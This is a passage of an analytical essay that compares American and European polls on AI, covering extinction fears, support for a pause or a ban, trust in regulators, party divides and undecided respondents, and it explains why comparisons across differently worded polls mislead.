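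Gallup's results show how much this second difference can matter. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. In Pew's survey, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in 23 of 25 countries. The surveys were more than a year apart, but a change in opinion would explain the contrast only if people had become much more positive about AI during a period of alarming news. More likely, many people feel positive about AI and also worry about it.

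Public feeling about AI can also be positive on balance while becoming less so. Three weeks after Chalfant's article, Putois (2026), in *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, presented a seven-country poll by the consultancy FGS Global as evidence that the public was turning against AI.

### Extinction and a pause

In the six-country poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, compared with 62.3% of the French, nearly two-thirds of Britons and smaller majorities of Germans and Spaniards. Support for a pause was 48% in the United States, within the European range of 45.1% to 50.8%. The gap between Americans and Europeans in general sentiment therefore appears on extinction only in Germany and Spain, and does not appear on the pause.

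If France had been as far below the United States on extinction as Europe was in Mandate's survey, the French figure would have been about 48%. People may judge what AI is doing now separately from what it could do later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some support for this. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite many warnings about human survival over the summer. Alternatively, Europeans may have become more worried during 2026 and caught up with Americans.

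YouGov's August 2025 list of possible causes of extinction also allows a direct comparison. In the United States, 16% put robots or AI among the three most likely causes. No country had a higher figure, and the lowest was 9%. But even a shared question can mislead, as the American results by party show. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (18% against 12%), though the difference was within the margin of error of about ±7 points. A year later, in the six-country poll, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk.

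Democrats may have become more worried about AI in the meantime, but they also used more of their choices on other threats. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans. If Europeans were more likely than Americans to choose climate change, they could also have fewer choices left for AI.

### American polls without a European counterpart

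Pollsters have asked Americans many more questions about slowing or stopping AI than they have asked Europeans. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

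In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, released a poll with a statement calling for its prohibition. In the poll, 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never exist, and another 34% would allow its development only after it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the institute.

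In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligent systems. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Because the question combined the pause with the ban, we can't tell from the answers how many people wanted both. Some people who cared only about the ban may have supported the proposal, and others may have opposed it because of the pause.

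Results differ widely even within the United States. Data for Progress published its 68% on 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation. Public First found 48% support for a pause the following week. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac reported a poll with four possible answers, in which only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety and 47% chose slowing down instead. That month's news can hardly explain the fall from 68% to 30%, since it should have increased support for stopping.

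These American results span 38 points, far more than the gap between any two countries on Public First's pause question. A comparison with a European figure can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on the American result used. Each row below gives two real results and the mistaken inference a reader might draw from them.

| American result | European result | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|
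| 68% support a pause and a ban (Data for Progress) | 45.1% of Germans want a pause (Public First) | Americans are much keener on a pause |
| 64% think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 42% of the French want a sharp slowdown or a pause (CeSIA) | Americans worry more about speed |
| 86% accept slower AI for safety standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 59% of Germans put regulation first (YouGov) | Americans want regulation more |
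| 30% would never develop superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute) | 60% of Britons would ban it (ControlAI) | Britons are twice as keen on a ban |
| About 80% think human control highly important (AP-NORC) | 92% of Germans want an off-switch (Bitkom) | Germans care more about control |

The gap in the first row is 23 points. When Americans and Germans answer the same question, the gap is three points, which is within the margin of error.

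The second row compares answers to different questions, and people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a sharp slowdown. CeSIA's poll also predates the summer's events.

In the third row, Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal, while YouGov asked respondents to choose between regulation and free development. Many people in Germany who chose neither might have agreed to safety standards if YouGov had offered no alternative.

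The British figure in the fourth row looks high next to the American one partly because the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans offered a middle answer, which 34% chose. Adding them to the American figure gives 64%, close to the British 60%. But that isn't a fair comparison either, because those respondents would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions.

AP-NORC's 80%, in the last row, leaves out people who considered human control only somewhat important. Including such answers can raise a total substantially. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans thought it very important to establish guardrails for AI, and 91% thought it very or somewhat important. German respondents simply judged a statement.

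The closest British match to Quinnipiac's question on survival is YouGov's from December 2025. In Britain, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. The American figures were 73% and 38%. More Americans may well have been very concerned because only they had heard the warnings before answering.

Patterns within each country are somewhat safer to compare than percentages. Misuse was well ahead of autonomous AI as a concern in both the US and Germany. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI doing harm. In Bitkom's German poll, 80% worried about misuse and 49% about autonomous AI wiping out humanity. The percentages aren't comparable because Americans had to choose one danger, while Germans could agree with both statements.

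Differences by age are less consistent. Older Germans were more likely than younger ones to fear extinction, but among Americans, 21% of those under 30 and only 11% of those aged 65 and over put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that AP-NORC also found more concern about AI's speed among Americans under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. In France, too, support for a pause was highest among the youngest adults, so the greater fear among older people may be specific to Germany rather than typical of Europe.

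### Trust in regulators

People might worry less about AI if they expect someone to regulate it well. In Pew's survey, 70% of Germans and 68% of the Dutch trusted their own country to do so, compared with 44% of Americans, 37% of Italians and 22% of Greeks. Across the ten European countries, concern was higher where trust was lower, with a correlation of −0.82 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

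This pattern fits Italy and Greece but explains only part of the American figure. A straight line fitted to the ten European results predicts that about 40% of people in a country with America's level of trust would be mainly concerned. The actual American figure was 50%, and the European average was 37%, so by this estimate lower trust accounts for roughly three points of the 13-point gap. France had nearly the same level of trust as the United States but much less concern.

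The British trusted their country to regulate AI slightly more than Spaniards did (57% against 55%), but they were far more negative about AI in YouGov's survey.

Trust may also depend partly on how people feel about AI. Poushter and colleagues report that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it, perhaps because they think there is less for a regulator to do. Pew asked Americans about trust in March and about their feelings in June, using separate samples, so its data can't show whether the same Americans were both distrustful and concerned.

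### News coverage and experience of AI

Another explanation is that Americans hear more about AI, and particularly about its dangers. Pew's survey gives little support to the idea that they hear more about AI in general. The share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI was slightly higher in France and Germany than in the United States, but concern was much lower. Among the ten European countries, concern tended to be a little lower where more people had heard a lot (a correlation of about −0.4).

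But the number of stories matters less if their tone differs. English-speaking countries share a lot of news and social media, which could help explain why Britain, Canada and Australia resemble the United States. Pollsters could test this by comparing Danes or Dutch people who follow English-language news with those of the same age and education who don't. None of these surveys did so. Tone can't fully explain fear of extinction, because the French saw almost the same risk as Americans did in September 2026.

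Social Europe's article suggests instead that Americans have already experienced more of AI's downsides. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 21% to 32% in European countries. The article also argues that the wave of job losses attributed to AI has not yet reached Europe.

YouGov's results give less support to the argument about jobs. In English-speaking countries, 33–36% of people were worried about their future careers, compared with 21–28% on the continent. But worry about current jobs did not divide the countries this way. In the United States, 22% of workers were worried, in the middle of the 16–27% range for all nine countries. If Americans disliked AI mainly because of losses they had already seen, they should have been unusually worried about their current jobs.

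People in English-speaking countries may also use AI less. In Mandate's survey, 37% of Britons, 47% of Americans and 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week. That would fit Chilson's argument that fear reflects a lack of experience, but people who dislike AI also have less reason to use it. Social Europe's article argues for the second explanation, because AI gets so much attention in British and American media that few people there can be unaware of it.

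### Party politics

American opinion on AI now differs by party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats thought AI's risks were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). According to a Social Europe article, hostility to AI on the left is an Anglo-American phenomenon. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and the United Kingdom considered AI harmful, while positive and neutral answers were more common among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

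This division is too recent to explain why Americans were already more negative than continental Europeans in August 2025. That month, 45% of Trump voters and 37% of Harris voters felt negative about AI, compared with 21% of Spaniards. The difference between Trump and Harris voters was, if anything, the reverse of the later pattern, though it was within its margin of error of about ±9 points.

Party politics may have widened the gap since then. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among American liberals between 2023 and September 2026. If liberals make up three in ten adults, this alone would raise the national figure by about six points. The Republican president's opposition to slowing AI down could have contributed to the change, since many Democrats distrust what he supports.

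Whether Americans are more divided than Europeans depends on the question. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was nine points on the Sanders–Casar bill (72% against 63%) and about 25 points on whether AI is developing too fast. In Germany, the gap between Green and AfD voters was 11 points on a conditional halt but 44 points on worldwide rules. The German gaps are between the two parties furthest apart out of five or more, which makes them look larger than a gap between two big parties.

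### Undecided publics

Continental Europeans may also seem less worried because fewer of them have made up their minds. In Mandate's survey, 45% of people in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany were neutral or gave no answer when asked about AI's merits. Social Europe's article contrasts them with publics that have already formed a view, but it gives no equivalent figure for Americans. Since 50% of Americans were negative, up to half could have been undecided too.

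YouGov found a much smaller difference in August 2025, when about 42% of Spaniards and 36% of Americans had neither a positive nor a negative view. That gap can't explain much of the contrast between the two countries, because the Spaniards who had a view were mostly positive and the Americans mostly negative.

Indecision probably matters more in Germany. In Pew's survey, the share who were mainly concerned was 21 points lower there than in the United States, but the share who were mainly excited was only seven points higher. Most of the difference came from Germans who felt equally concerned and excited. Since they already have some concerns, it might not take much bad news for them to become mainly concerned.
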